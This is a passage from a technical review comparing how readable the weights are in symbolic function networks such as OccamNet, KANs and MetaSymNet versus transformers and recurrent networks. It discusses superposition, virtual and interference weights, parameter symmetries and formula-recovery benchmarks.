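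Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same property of logarithms in their symbolic function network, *UniSymNet*. Since x₁x₂ = exp(ln x₁ + ln x₂) for positive inputs, the network needs no product or division units, and a weight in front of a logarithm becomes an exponent. For example, exp(2 ln x₁ − ln x₂) is x₁²/x₂. They argue that EQL-type networks often produce overly complex formulas because training starts from a fixed, fully connected structure. In UniSymNet, a transformer trained beforehand proposes the connections, and an optimiser then fits only their weights. This makes the symbolic network sparse from the start, but its structure depends on a transformer whose own weights nobody can read.

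### Learned curves in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, has no named functions at first. Each connection carries its own learned curve, a function of one variable, and each unit adds up the curves that reach it:

y_j = φ_j1(x₁) + φ_j2(x₂) + … + φ_jn(xₙ)

Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, give the standard form of such a curve:

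φ(x) = w_b · SiLU(x) + w_s · (c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + … )

SiLU is a fixed smooth function similar to ReLU. The functions B₁, B₂ and so on are B-splines, bumps that each cover a short stretch of the input range. Each weight c_m sets the height of one bump. A reader can learn almost nothing from one weight alone, but the whole curve has only one input, so anyone can plot it, which is an advantage over a dense network. The plot does not yet give a formula, because writing the curve out exactly means listing a polynomial for every stretch.

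To get a formula, a later step replaces the curves with named functions. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Train the KAN and remove the units that contribute little.
2. Sample each remaining curve at many points.
3. For every function g in a library, such as sine, exponential or square, fit the four constants in a · g(bx + c) + d to the sampled points.
4. Keep the function that fits best, sometimes with a bonus for simpler ones.
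5. Briefly retrain the constants in the whole network, and combine the functions into one expression.

The result approximates the trained KAN. The quality of the approximation depends on steps 3 and 4, which have attracted most of the criticism.

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, note that several functions often fit the same curve about equally well. This is easy to produce with four free constants. Between 0 and 1, the function 8 − 8 cos(0.5x) stays within about 0.02 of x², so noise in the learned curve could determine which one is chosen. At x = 10, the cosine function gives 5.7 and x² gives 100. The fitting can also get stuck in local minima, so a new random seed may produce a different "best" function for the same connection. A bonus for simpler functions doesn't obviously help. Sovrano and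 colleagues switched it off in their experiments because a hand-assigned complexity score can decide near-ties for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

Their second objection is that the procedure treats each curve in isolation. A small error in an early layer changes the inputs to every curve after it, and the errors add up or multiply through the later layers.

They propose judging each candidate by its effect on the whole network. Their program replaces the most important remaining curve with a candidate function, retrains the full network for 100 steps, and records the error. It then restores the network and tries the next candidate. After trying them all, it keeps the function that gave the lowest error and moves on to the next curve. With their library of 25 functions, this takes 2,500 training steps per curve.

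Sovrano and colleagues compared the methods on ten physics equations while varying the network's width, the penalty and the amount of pruning. On seven of the ten, a version of the new procedure had the lowest median error. In the most extreme case, the median squared error fell from 9.49 to 0.02, though the better network also used a different type of curve. On the other three equations, the standard one-at-a-time replacement did best, again with that other type of curve, so the way a KAN represents its curves also matters. The new procedure also had far more computation available, and they say that their comparison does not isolate the effect of judging candidates in context. Their main measure was prediction error, which can be low even when the formula is wrong.

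Bagrow and Bongard raise a more basic problem, which is that a trained curve may not correspond to any named function. They trained a KAN with a multiplication unit on sin(x)/x. Its predictions were accurate, but neither factor looked like a sine or like 1/x. This can happen because multiplying one factor by almost any function h(x) and dividing the other by the same h(x) leaves the product unchanged. Nothing in ordinary training favours the version that a person would recognise.

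They measure this with symbolic fidelity, the share of active curves that a short expression can match within a set tolerance. (The term refers to whether the curves have simple formulas, not whether a readout is faithful.) For data on the strength of concrete, they trained standard KANs with 448 curves. When each curve had to be matched by one named function, with an error of at most 1 per cent of the curve's standard deviation, the median share was 0 per cent. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, it was 26 per cent. Replacing each curve in these networks with a single named function would therefore have changed most of the curves noticeably.

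Their own design, S2KAN, builds in the named functions during training. Each curve is a sum of terms from a dictionary, plus an optional spline, and each term has a gate that training can close. A penalty on the expected number of parameters favours closing as many gates as possible. On the concrete data, the typical S2KAN kept 61 curves and no splines, and a single function matched 78 per cent of the active curves at the strict tolerance. Predictions were slightly worse, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.894 against 0.915. On superconductor data, the share of curves matched by a single function improved much less, from 0 to 19 per cent.

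Bagrow and Bongard caution that these figures may favour S2KAN, because the functions used to score the curves can overlap with the dictionary it trains on. They also note that the measure scores each curve separately, so a network with a perfect score can still produce a cumbersome formula.

### Choosing one function per unit

Another way to avoid replacing curves afterwards is to make each unit settle on one function before training ends. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, start each unit with several weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, usually three. Each sum goes into a blend of all the primitives in the library, with softmax probabilities as the blending proportions. As training proceeds, a falling temperature and a penalty on undecided blends push these probabilities towards 0 or 1. The program then "hardens" the network by keeping one sum and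 one primitive per unit, and a final round of training adjusts the remaining constants. Each unit is left with

A · f(γ(w · h + b) + β) + B

where h is the list of outputs from the previous layer and f is the chosen primitive.

This determines which function each unit applies, but w is still a full list of multipliers, and the training objective does not penalize its size. An optional gate can remove entire units. It worked well on a toy problem whose target was x², where the network kept one unit with the primitive x and one with x², and dropped the other two.

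In the experiments on differential equations, Faroughi and colleagues turned the unit gates off. One of the equations had the solution sin³(6x), which equals (3 sin(6x) − sin(18x))/4. Their network had four layers of six units, so the connections between its layers alone used 108 multipliers. It fitted the solution with an error of 0.06 per cent on a short interval and 0.9 per cent on one twice as long. Faroughi and colleagues took the many sines and cosines among the chosen primitives as a sign that the network had found the right structure. This is weak evidence, because two of the five primitives in the library were sine and cosine, which are good at fitting any wavy curve. The first layer also changed between the two runs, from a cosine, two exponentials and three squares to three sines, a cosine and two copies of x, although the solution was the same. Each unit computes a named function,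 but a formula nested four deep with over a hundred constants is hardly more usable than a dense network.

### Trees and hand-built compositions

A tree starts with few connections. Building symbolic networks as trees goes back at least to 2009, when Eskander and Atiya described the Symbolic Function Network. Their method builds a tree from powers, exponentials and logarithms, adding and removing parts to balance accuracy against size.

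Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that an L1 penalty alone rarely reduces an EQL to one or two connections per unit without losing accuracy. Their *MetaSymNet* is a tree in which each internal node has only two inputs. The node applies every candidate operation to them, blends the results using softmax probabilities, multiplies by a constant and adds another constant. Leaves choose among the input variables in a similar way.

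After some training, the program keeps the most probable operation at each internal node and refits the constants. If R² is still below 0.9999, it turns the nodes back into blends and starts another round. Between rounds, a leaf that has settled on an operation gets branches, and an internal node that has settled on a variable loses the branches below it. The final tree is easy to read because each node has one operation and two constants. However, a tree cannot reuse an intermediate result, so any expression the formula needs twice has to appear twice.

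In *Compositional Function Networks* (Li, 2026), the designer chooses most of the structure, arranging nodes from a library in sequence, in parallel, or as alternatives that other nodes switch between. The nodes have named parameters, such as the amplitude, frequency and phase of a sinusoidal node. To fit sin(x) + x², one would add a sinusoidal node to a polynomial node, and after training the amplitude and frequency should be close to 1 and the phase close to 0. These parameters can be read without decoding or pruning.

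That example is easy because the designer already knew the form of the answer. The readability of larger networks depends on which nodes they contain. The same library includes a general linear node, which is an ordinary table of weights, and a convolution node with learned filters like those in standard image classifiers. Li reports 96.24 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a common set of small labelled photographs, using deep hierarchical networks. The convolution node is part of the library's design for deep networks, and giving it a name does not make its thousands of filter weights easier to read. The switching nodes also complicate the formula because they blend the alternatives in proportion to their scores, so the exact formula at any point usually includes all of them.

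The table compares the main designs. Its last column assumes that the reader writes down every remaining constant in full.

| Design | Meaning of a weight | Source of sparsity | Extra steps before reading | Readout and trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OccamNet | Score for a connection | One connection per input slot | Find the most probable path; look up the constants | Exact if the network runs that path |
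| Equation Learner | Multiplier in a weighted sum | Penalty on weights; small weights set to zero | Retrain without the penalty; choose among many networks | Exact for the pruned network; approximate if the printed formula drops more weights |
| SymbolNet | Multiplier in a weighted sum | Trained thresholds for weights, inputs and operations | Choose a target sparsity | Exact for the pruned network |
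| KAN with curves replaced | Height of one piece of a curve, until the replacement | Removal of weak units | Fit a named function to every curve; retrain the constants | Approximation to the trained KAN |
| S2KAN | Multiplier of a named function or a spline piece | Gates with a penalty on the number of parameters | Drop terms whose gates have closed | Exact, but may still contain splines |
| Symbolic-KAN | Selection score during training; multiplier afterwards | One primitive and one weighted sum per unit; optional removal of units | Harden the choices; retrain the constants | Exact for the hardened network, not for the earlier blend |
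| MetaSymNet | Selection score, or a constant at a node | Tree with at most two inputs per node | Fix the choices; refit the constants; repeat if the fit is poor | Exact for the final tree, not for the earlier blend |
| Compositional Function Network | Named parameter, such as a frequency, or an ordinary weight in linear and convolution nodes | The designer's choice of nodes | None | Exact, but long if the nodes are large |

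## Why the weights of transformers and recurrent networks are hard to read

Transformers and recurrent networks use their weights as multipliers, as the Equation Learner does, but they usually have far more weights. Size is only part of why they are hard to read, because a reader may learn almost nothing from a single weight even in a network with two or three units.

### One function, many sets of weights

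Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c also leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z).

Each of these three networks multiplies its two unit values by the numbers beside them and adds the results:

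| Version | First unit | Multiplier | Second unit | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | ReLU(3x − 6) | 2 | ReLU(x − 5) | −4 |
| Swapped | ReLU(x − 5) | −4 | ReLU(3x − 6) | 2 |
| Rescaled | ReLU(0.3x − 0.6) | 20 | ReLU(8x − 40) | −0.5 |

All three compute the same function. At x = 6, for example, each gives 24 − 4 = 20. Someone who saw only the multipliers in the last row might think the second unit hardly matters.

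Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, count the weight settings that compute the same function. A layer with d units has d! orderings, about 3.6 million for ten units, and each unit can also be rescaled freely. They prove that, within a broad class of mathematical maps, only reordering and rescaling preserve a ReLU network's function for every setting of its weights. Particular settings can allow other changes, which *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) studies. For example, 2 · ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(−x) + 3 gives the same line as the four-unit network for 2x + 3, but no reordering or rescaling of that network's thirteen numbers produces it.

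These symmetries make it pointless to read one weight alone or to compare two networks weight by weight, but they do not hide the function. In every version in the table, one unit bends the graph at x = 2 and raises the slope by 6, and the other bends it at x = 5 and lowers the slope by 4. A reader can work this out from any of the three rows, since each change in slope is the unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. Deng and colleagues also cite algorithms that reconstruct an unknown ReLU network's weights, up to order and scale, from its outputs on chosen inputs.

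Rescaling does not work for tanh, an S-shaped activation function common in recurrent networks. However, flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

### Three features in two dimensions

Putting the units in a standard order and fixing their scales would help a lot if each unit stood for one thing. Often it doesn't, and superposition is a leading explanation. A network in superposition stores more features, meaning properties of its input, than it has dimensions, so the features have to share units and weights. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a small network that compresses a list of features x and then tries to restore it:

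h = Wx, output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here Wᵀ is the table W with its rows and columns exchanged. With three features and two dimensions, W could be:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First dimension | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second dimension | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The three columns are arrows at 120 degrees to each other. Neither row belongs to one feature, so a reader who looked for the meaning of the first dimension would find a mixture of all three. Multiplying W by Wᵀ shows what happens to each feature. Its restored value, before the ReLU, is its own value minus half of each of the others. With b at zero, this gives:

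| Input features | Before the ReLU | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly because the ReLU removes the two negative numbers. Two active features weaken each other, and the weaker one can vanish. Three active features cancel out completely. This interference is worth tolerating only if features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained such a network on five features of unequal importance, again with two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

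Larger networks can pack features together with much less interference between any two. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use a formula for the smallest possible average squared overlap between r features in m dimensions:

(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

For three features in two dimensions this is 1/4, the square of the 0.5 above. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.0009, so a typical overlap is only 0.03. However, the noise on each feature grows with the number of other features active at the same time. Guo and colleagues studied models trained on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. They found that the models represented more features than they had dimensions at every width plotted, although the narrowest models left many features out.

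In all these experiments, the researchers chose the features, so they knew what to look for. In a real network, a reader first has to find the features. The 2022 paper also warns that it is very unclear how far its results carry over to real networks.

### Connections through a shared vector

Even a reader who knew a transformer's features would not find the connections between them in any one matrix, or table of weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the parts of a transformer as communicating through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list by multiplying it by one matrix and writes to it by adding the output of another. They call the effective weight between two parts a virtual weight, which is the product of the first part's output weights and the second part's input weights.

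Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions, and a unit that detects capital letters adds (0.6, 0.8) to it when active. Two later units, P and Q, read from the stream with the weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The virtual weight from the detector to P is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the one to Q is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Q therefore receives nothing from the detector, even though its input weights are as large as P's.

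The individual numbers are also arbitrary, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, does not change the model's behaviour. After one such rotation, the detector writes (1, 0), P reads with (1, 0) and Q reads with (0, −1). All six numbers have changed, but the virtual weights are still 1 and 0.

Attention makes the products longer because information that travels from one word to another passes through two more matrices. The attention score then scales the result. Since this score depends on the input, no fixed number fully describes the connection between the words.

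The stream also carries information for far more neurons than it has dimensions. According to the 2021 paper, a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer, the layers before it contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers after it. All these neurons communicate through the same stream.

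### Weights that look meaningful and do nothing useful

When features share dimensions, the connections between them interfere too. The toy network with three features is supposed to copy each feature to itself, so its useful virtual weights are the three 1s. It also has a virtual weight of −0.5 between every pair of different features. These are interference weights, connections that exist only because the features share dimensions and that are useless or harmful for the network's task.

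The −0.5s are easy to spot here because the task is known. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would not have separated the two kinds. The paper describes these results as very preliminary.

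A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. Their paper, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, used a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 4,096. The researchers replaced its feed-forward neurons with a transcoder, a separately trained substitute whose 4,096 features are easier to interpret, and kept the remaining error as a correction. They then multiplied out all the matrices between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual ones.

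They scored virtual weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. They computed this for every weight over about 537 million tokens. A weight's *helpfulness* is how much the model's loss, or prediction error, rises when they remove it. Removing a harmful weight lowers the loss, so its helpfulness is negative. Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but measuring it for every weight would have taken too much computation.

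In one example, the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output is for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. It rarely has much effect because other paths outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". The top continuations by effectiveness are "T" and "E", which are both sensible.

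Large weights sometimes do show what a feature does. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the pieces of Chinese characters that it should predict. But the weights of a feature that responds to line breaks in code can mislead a reader even when none of the connections is useless. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, which suggests that it detects position. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. The real signal comes from attention to surrounding code, while strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop the feature from responding to those tokens. The weight from the line-break token is small and easy to miss.

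Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide, since the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but weights of middling effectiveness were a mix of both. Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the full model's loss of 3.38 nats by about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15 per cent still amounts to about 50 million virtual weights, some 17 times the number of weights in the original model.

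Selecting weights by measuring their helpfulness directly might not shorten the list much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, although for some of these the true value could be zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total benefit. That would be about 8 million weights, still more than the model started with, and they did not test how a model with only those weights would perform.

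The "utions" example is strong evidence that interference weights exist in trained transformers, because both ends of that connection are tokens, and nobody had to interpret a feature to understand it. The counts are weaker evidence about how many weights a reader would need. They depend on the chosen features, and Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice would make the same model much sparser. (Other researchers avoid the problem by training transformers with most weights at zero.)

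### The same matrix at every step

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, so changing one weight changes every step. The simplest example has one unit and no activation function:

h_new = λh + x

*Recurrent neural networks* uses this equation to explain what it calls the curse of memory: the longer a network retains information, the more sensitive its state becomes to small changes in its weights.

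If the first input is 1 and all later inputs are 0, the amount that remains after t further steps is λᵗ:

| λ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.64 |

Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the remaining amount about 2.6 times larger after ten steps and more than 100 times larger after fifty. A reader can still interpret λ as the share that remains after each step, but its importance depends on how many steps the network runs.

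With two units, even the sign of a connection can mislead. Suppose h₁ becomes 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ at each step, while h₂ becomes −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. The first unit's weight on itself is positive, but if h₁ starts at 1 and h₂ at 0, h₁ goes to 0.8, then 0.28, then −0.35, because part of the signal returns through the second unit with its sign reversed. The effect over three steps is given by the cube of the weight matrix, which, like a transformer's virtual weights, has to be computed from the stored weights.

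An activation function makes the effect of an input depend on the current state as well. Take a single unit with

h_new = tanh(3h + x)

Without input, a state slightly above zero climbs to about 0.995 and stays there, and one slightly below zero falls to −0.995, so the unit stores a sign. An input of 1 raises the state by 0.76 if it is at zero, by 0.03 if it is at −0.995, and by only 0.004 if it is at 0.995, although the input's weight is 1 in all three cases. If the recurrent weight were 0.9 instead of 3, the unit would gradually lose its sign, while at 1.1 it would settle near 0.5 or −0.5. The unit can keep a sign only if the recurrent weight is above 1, but a reader has to know how the equation behaves over time to see that.

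In *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024) trained thousands of LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on hundreds of related tasks involving formal languages and images of digits. They then used other neural networks to summarise each LSTM, either from its weights or from its responses to test sequences. The networks that used responses were clearly better at the hardest problem, which was identifying the exact task an LSTM had learned.

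This fits the view that recurrent weights are hard to read, but the weights were read by neural networks, and a better method might extract more from them. Unlike reading weights, observing behaviour also cannot distinguish two LSTMs that compute the same function in different ways. In some cases, researchers have turned trained recurrent networks into programs.

### What symbolic networks avoid

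OccamNet avoids superposition and interference weights by design when it runs one path at a time. Each input slot takes one value from one named unit, so no number has to represent two intermediate results. The units also connect without a shared vector between them, so a reader can find a connection without multiplying matrices.

An OccamNet can still contain high weights that have no effect, like the one on the unused sine in the ten-weight example. But a reader can identify such a weight from the connections alone, whereas deciding whether the "utions" weight in the transformer mattered required knowing which tokens occur together in the training text.

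This design needs a separate unit for every intermediate result. That is practical for a short formula, but Guo and colleagues note that researchers have extracted millions of feature directions from large language models. Giving each one its own unit would require an OccamNet far larger than any described so far, and nobody knows whether such a network could be trained or its readout understood. Comparing the weights of the one-layer OccamNet in OccamLLM with those of a full-sized transformer therefore doesn't separate the effect of design from the effect of size.

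Equation Learners have less protection. Their units receive weighted sums, so three inputs could feed two identity units with exactly the weights from the superposition example. The penalty on weights discourages this, and so do the problems researchers usually test these networks on. A physics formula has a handful of inputs that are nearly always nonzero, and the toy network with five features showed no superposition under similar conditions. Stacked layers of weighted sums also multiply matrices together, as in a transformer, but with two small layers a reader can do that multiplication by hand. These networks seem to avoid both problems mainly because they are small and sparse, and a large Equation Learner trained on text might well have them.

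In all the symbolic networks, different weight settings can give the same function. Units with the same primitive can swap places, so 16 copies of sine in one layer have about 21 trillion equivalent orderings. A product unit in an Equation Learner gives the same result if one factor doubles and the other halves. In OccamNet, only the differences between a node's weights matter, so weights of 102 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2 and 0. Costa and colleagues point out that infinitely many weight settings give the same probabilities, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this property of softmax among the standard symmetries of neural networks.

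Writing out a symbolic network as a formula removes most of this duplication. The formula drops the order of the units, and multiplying out its constants removes the arbitrary scales. But named functions create a harder kind of duplication because they obey identities. For example, OccamNet's formula sin(2x) / (2 sin(x)) and the formula sin(x + π/2) both represent the cosine, but reordering and rescaling can't turn one into the other. Each new primitive can add more identities. In this one respect, a typical ReLU network is simpler, since reordering and rescaling account for most of its duplicates.

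Reusing the same function over time is just as much of a problem for symbolic networks. Costa and colleagues also used OccamNet to look for rules that are applied repeatedly to their own output. One target squares x if it is below 2 and halves it otherwise, four times in a row. The rule is easy to understand, but the only obvious way to find out that a start at 1.4 leads to about 3.69 and a start at 1.5 leads to about 1.60 is to work through the steps.

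## Tests against known formulas

A readout is easiest to check when the correct formula is already known. A researcher picks a formula, computes data points from it, trains a symbolic function network on them, and compares the readout decoded from the weights with the original formula. Repeating this with different random seeds gives a recovery rate, the share of training runs whose readout equals the original formula.

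If the formula decoded from a network matches the known one, that is good evidence that both the training and the decoding worked. A mismatch is harder to interpret because either step could be at fault. For example, if the data came from x²(x + 1) and the network learned x³, decoding it as x³ is correct, but the run still counts as a failure. Even a match doesn't show that a person can use the formula, because a program usually checks for the match.

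The test also cannot compare a symbolic function network with a transformer that computes the function itself, because that transformer provides no formula to score. The transformers and recurrent networks in this section all write formulas as text. A high recovery rate for a symbolic network therefore shows that the formulas read from its weights are often right, but not that its weights are easier to read than a transformer's.

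Researchers also have to decide when a formula counts as matching the true one. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule, which accepts a formula if it differs from the true one only by a constant offset or a constant factor. So 5x² counts as x², but 2.01x² + 3x does not count as 2x² + 3x, although its values are much closer. A computer algebra program tries to prove the match, but no procedure can decide every case, so a correct but complicated readout may be rejected. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore also compared formulas numerically at 1,000 random points, and the two methods gave the same acceptance rates.

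### Ten runs per target

Costa and colleagues ran OccamNet ten times on each of 21 known targets. Dugan and colleagues later used six of these to compare it with Deep Symbolic Regression (DSR), the formula-writing recurrent network of Petersen and colleagues. These are early results on short formulas:

| Target | OccamNet recovery rate | Average seconds | DSR recovery rate | Average seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
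| 2x² + 3x | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 | 3 |
| sin(3x + 2) | 0.8 | 56 | 1.0 | 3 |
| sin(x) + sin(2x) + sin(3x) | 0.7 | 190 | 1.0 | 36 |
| (x² + x)/(x + 2) | 0.9 | 81 | 1.0 | 2 |
| x₀²(x₀ + 1)/x₁⁵ | 0.3 | 305 | 1.0 | 84 |
| x₀²/2 + (x₁ + 1)²/2 | 0.6 | 83 | 0.0 | 3,935 |

OccamNet recovered the formula in 43 of 60 runs and DSR in 50. With only ten runs per target, the success rate for each target is uncertain. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, and ten out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 70 per cent. The hand-picked primitives also made the task easier.

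On the fifth target, OccamNet often replaced x₀²(x₀ + 1) with x₀³. The two are fairly close when x₀ is large (1,100 and 1,000 at x₀ = 10). Even the successful runs needed many steps to find the missing 1. Costa and colleagues had expected similar trouble with (x² + x)/(x + 2), which equals x − 1 + 2/(x + 2) and is therefore close to a straight line for large x, but OccamNet found the correct formula nine times out of ten.

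OccamNet also did well on some targets with jumps. In all ten runs it recovered the rule that squares or halves a number four times. Two genetic programs, Eureqa and Eplex, which evolve a population of formulas by mutation and selection, never found it. However, both succeeded every time at sorting three numbers, while OccamNet succeeded only seven times.

Eureqa's failure on another target, 10.5x^3.1, shows why these tests count exact matches. Eureqa can't fit exponents that aren't whole numbers, and it returned formulas such as 11.6x³ + 0.161x⁴, with an R² of 0.999995. At x = 10 this formula differs from the true value by less than 0.1 per cent, but at x = 100 it is about two thirds too high. OccamNet recovered the right formula in every run. However, when Costa and colleagues asked it to approximate eˣ with a polynomial, it found 1 + x + x²/2 but never the next term, x³/6.

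### A cosine that is undefined at its peaks

Costa and colleagues counted eight of the ten runs on cos(x) as successes, although all eight gave the roundabout formula from earlier, sin(2x) / (2 sin(x)). This formula equals cos(x) except at multiples of π, where sin(x) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The cosine reaches its highest and lowest values at these points. Evaluating the formula at x = 0, for example, would give an error instead of the peak value of 1.

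The readout is also longer than necessary. It takes five operations with the available primitives, while the expected sin(x + π/2) takes three and is obviously a shifted sine wave. Both forms count as full successes in the recovery rate, so the rate doesn't measure whether a person would recognise the function from the readout or have to work it out.

### Formulas written one token at a time

DSR writes the formula x + 1 as plus, x, 1, in the order described earlier. The formula's probability is

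P(x + 1) = P(plus) × P(x, after plus) × P(1, after plus and x)

Suppose the network gives sine a probability of 0.55 as the first symbol and plus a probability of 0.45. After sine, it gives x a probability of 0.5. After plus, it gives x a probability of 0.9, and then 1 a probability of 0.9. Choosing the most likely symbol at each step produces sin(x), which has a probability of 0.275, even though x + 1 has a higher probability of 0.365.

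Pretrained transformers write formulas in the same way. The transformer of Biggio and colleagues leaves placeholders for the constants. The one in *End-to-end Symbolic Regression with Transformers* (Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2022) writes the constants too. It rounds each number to four digits and splits it into a sign, the digits and a power of ten, so cos(2.4242x) becomes cos, multiply, +, 2424, E-3, x. An optimiser then adjusts the constants, starting from the transformer's values.

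The optimiser's result can depend heavily on its starting values. For the target sin(10x) · exp(0.1y), the transformer produced sin(9.9x) · exp(0.1y), and the optimiser corrected the 9.9 to 10. When the optimiser started from random constants instead, it ended at −sin(0.095x) · exp(0.27y), which has the right form but constants far from the correct ones. Over 10,000 test functions, optimising the transformer's constants raised the share of formulas accurate to within 0.1 per cent at every test point from 9 per cent to 29 per cent.

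### Whether direct decoding helps

OccamNet's designers claim that its key advantage over DSR is an efficient search for the most probable formula. The recovery rates in the table can't confirm this, because the designers mostly did not use that search in these tests. DSR also did better on four of the six targets. The designers suspect that DSR failed on the last target because it can't reuse an intermediate result such as x₁ + 1 and has to write it out twice. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one target, and DSR had no trouble with the repeated factors in x₁⁵.

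A user who has the data can find a good formula without direct decoding by scoring every formula that the network samples and keeping the best, however improbable it was. The most probable formula may not be the one she wants. Kamienny and colleagues found that beam search, which keeps only the most likely partial formulas at each step, gave worse results than random sampling because its candidates were too similar, such as sin(x), sin(1.1x) and sin(0.9x).

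Even in a recurrent network, the most probable formula is hard to find only while probability is spread over many formulas. A formula can't be more probable than its beginning, so a search can discard every beginning that is less probable than the most probable complete formula found so far. If the most probable formula has a probability of 0.365, at most two beginnings of any length can be as probable, and the search is short. If its probability is one in a million, there could be up to a million such beginnings. OccamNet's search takes about the same time in both cases, because the choice at one node doesn't depend on the choices at others.

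The advantage is therefore partly computational, and it is largest early in training. The network's preferences among formulas are easier to read, but the final formula is no easier to read.

### The same formula in different trees

A symbolic network may be able to represent a formula and still never find it. Gupta (2026), in *Why Architecture Choice Matters in Symbolic Regression*, tested this in over 12,700 training runs on small trees in which every node applies the same operation:

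eml(a, b) = eᵃ − ln(b)

This operation and the constant 1 are enough to build every elementary function. For example, eml(x, 1) is eˣ, because ln(1) is zero. Because every node applies the same operation, the target formulas differ only in the shape of the tree and the positions of x and y.

Gupta compared three designs with three levels of nodes. One offers x at every node but y only at the bottom. Another offers both variables only at the bottom, and the last offers them at the bottom and at the top node. All three can represent every target. During training each node blends its options, and at the end the program makes it keep a single one. A run succeeds if the resulting formula matches the target at 500 random points. The table gives recovery rates in per cent, from 64 runs per target for the design with x everywhere and 256 for the others:

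| Target | x at every node | Variables at the bottom | Variables at the bottom and top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eml(eml(1, eml(y, x)), 1) | 100 | 17 | 0.4 |
| eml(1, eml(eml(x, y), 1)) | 0 | 99.6 | 96 |
| eml(1, eml(1, eml(x, y))) | 0 | 39.5 | 0 |
| eml(1, eml(1, eml(y, x))) | 100 | not run | 0 |

The design with x everywhere can do everything the bottom-only design can, and more. Yet it never found the second target, which the bottom-only design found almost every time. For positive y, that target is just e − eˣ + ln(y). The last two rows differ only in the order of x and y, yet the same design went from 0 out of 64 to 64 out of 64.

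In Gupta's 3,776 attempts, no design recovered a balanced tree, in which both inputs of the top node are themselves eml operations on two further inputs. Each run ended in a definite formula that anyone could read from the tree and that matched what the tree computed, but none of these formulas was the target. A network can therefore be readable and faithful but still useless for discovering the law.

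Gupta's explanation is that training fails when the signal for adjusting x is too strong relative to the signal for adjusting y. In the design with x everywhere, the ratio of the two signals was 0.67 on a target it always recovered and 1.58 on one it never recovered. But with a different operation, the same design had a ratio of 1.19 and recovered the target every time, so a ratio above 1 does not always prevent recovery. Gupta presents the measurements as a correlation. Three of the four predictions Gupta made before the later experiments were false.

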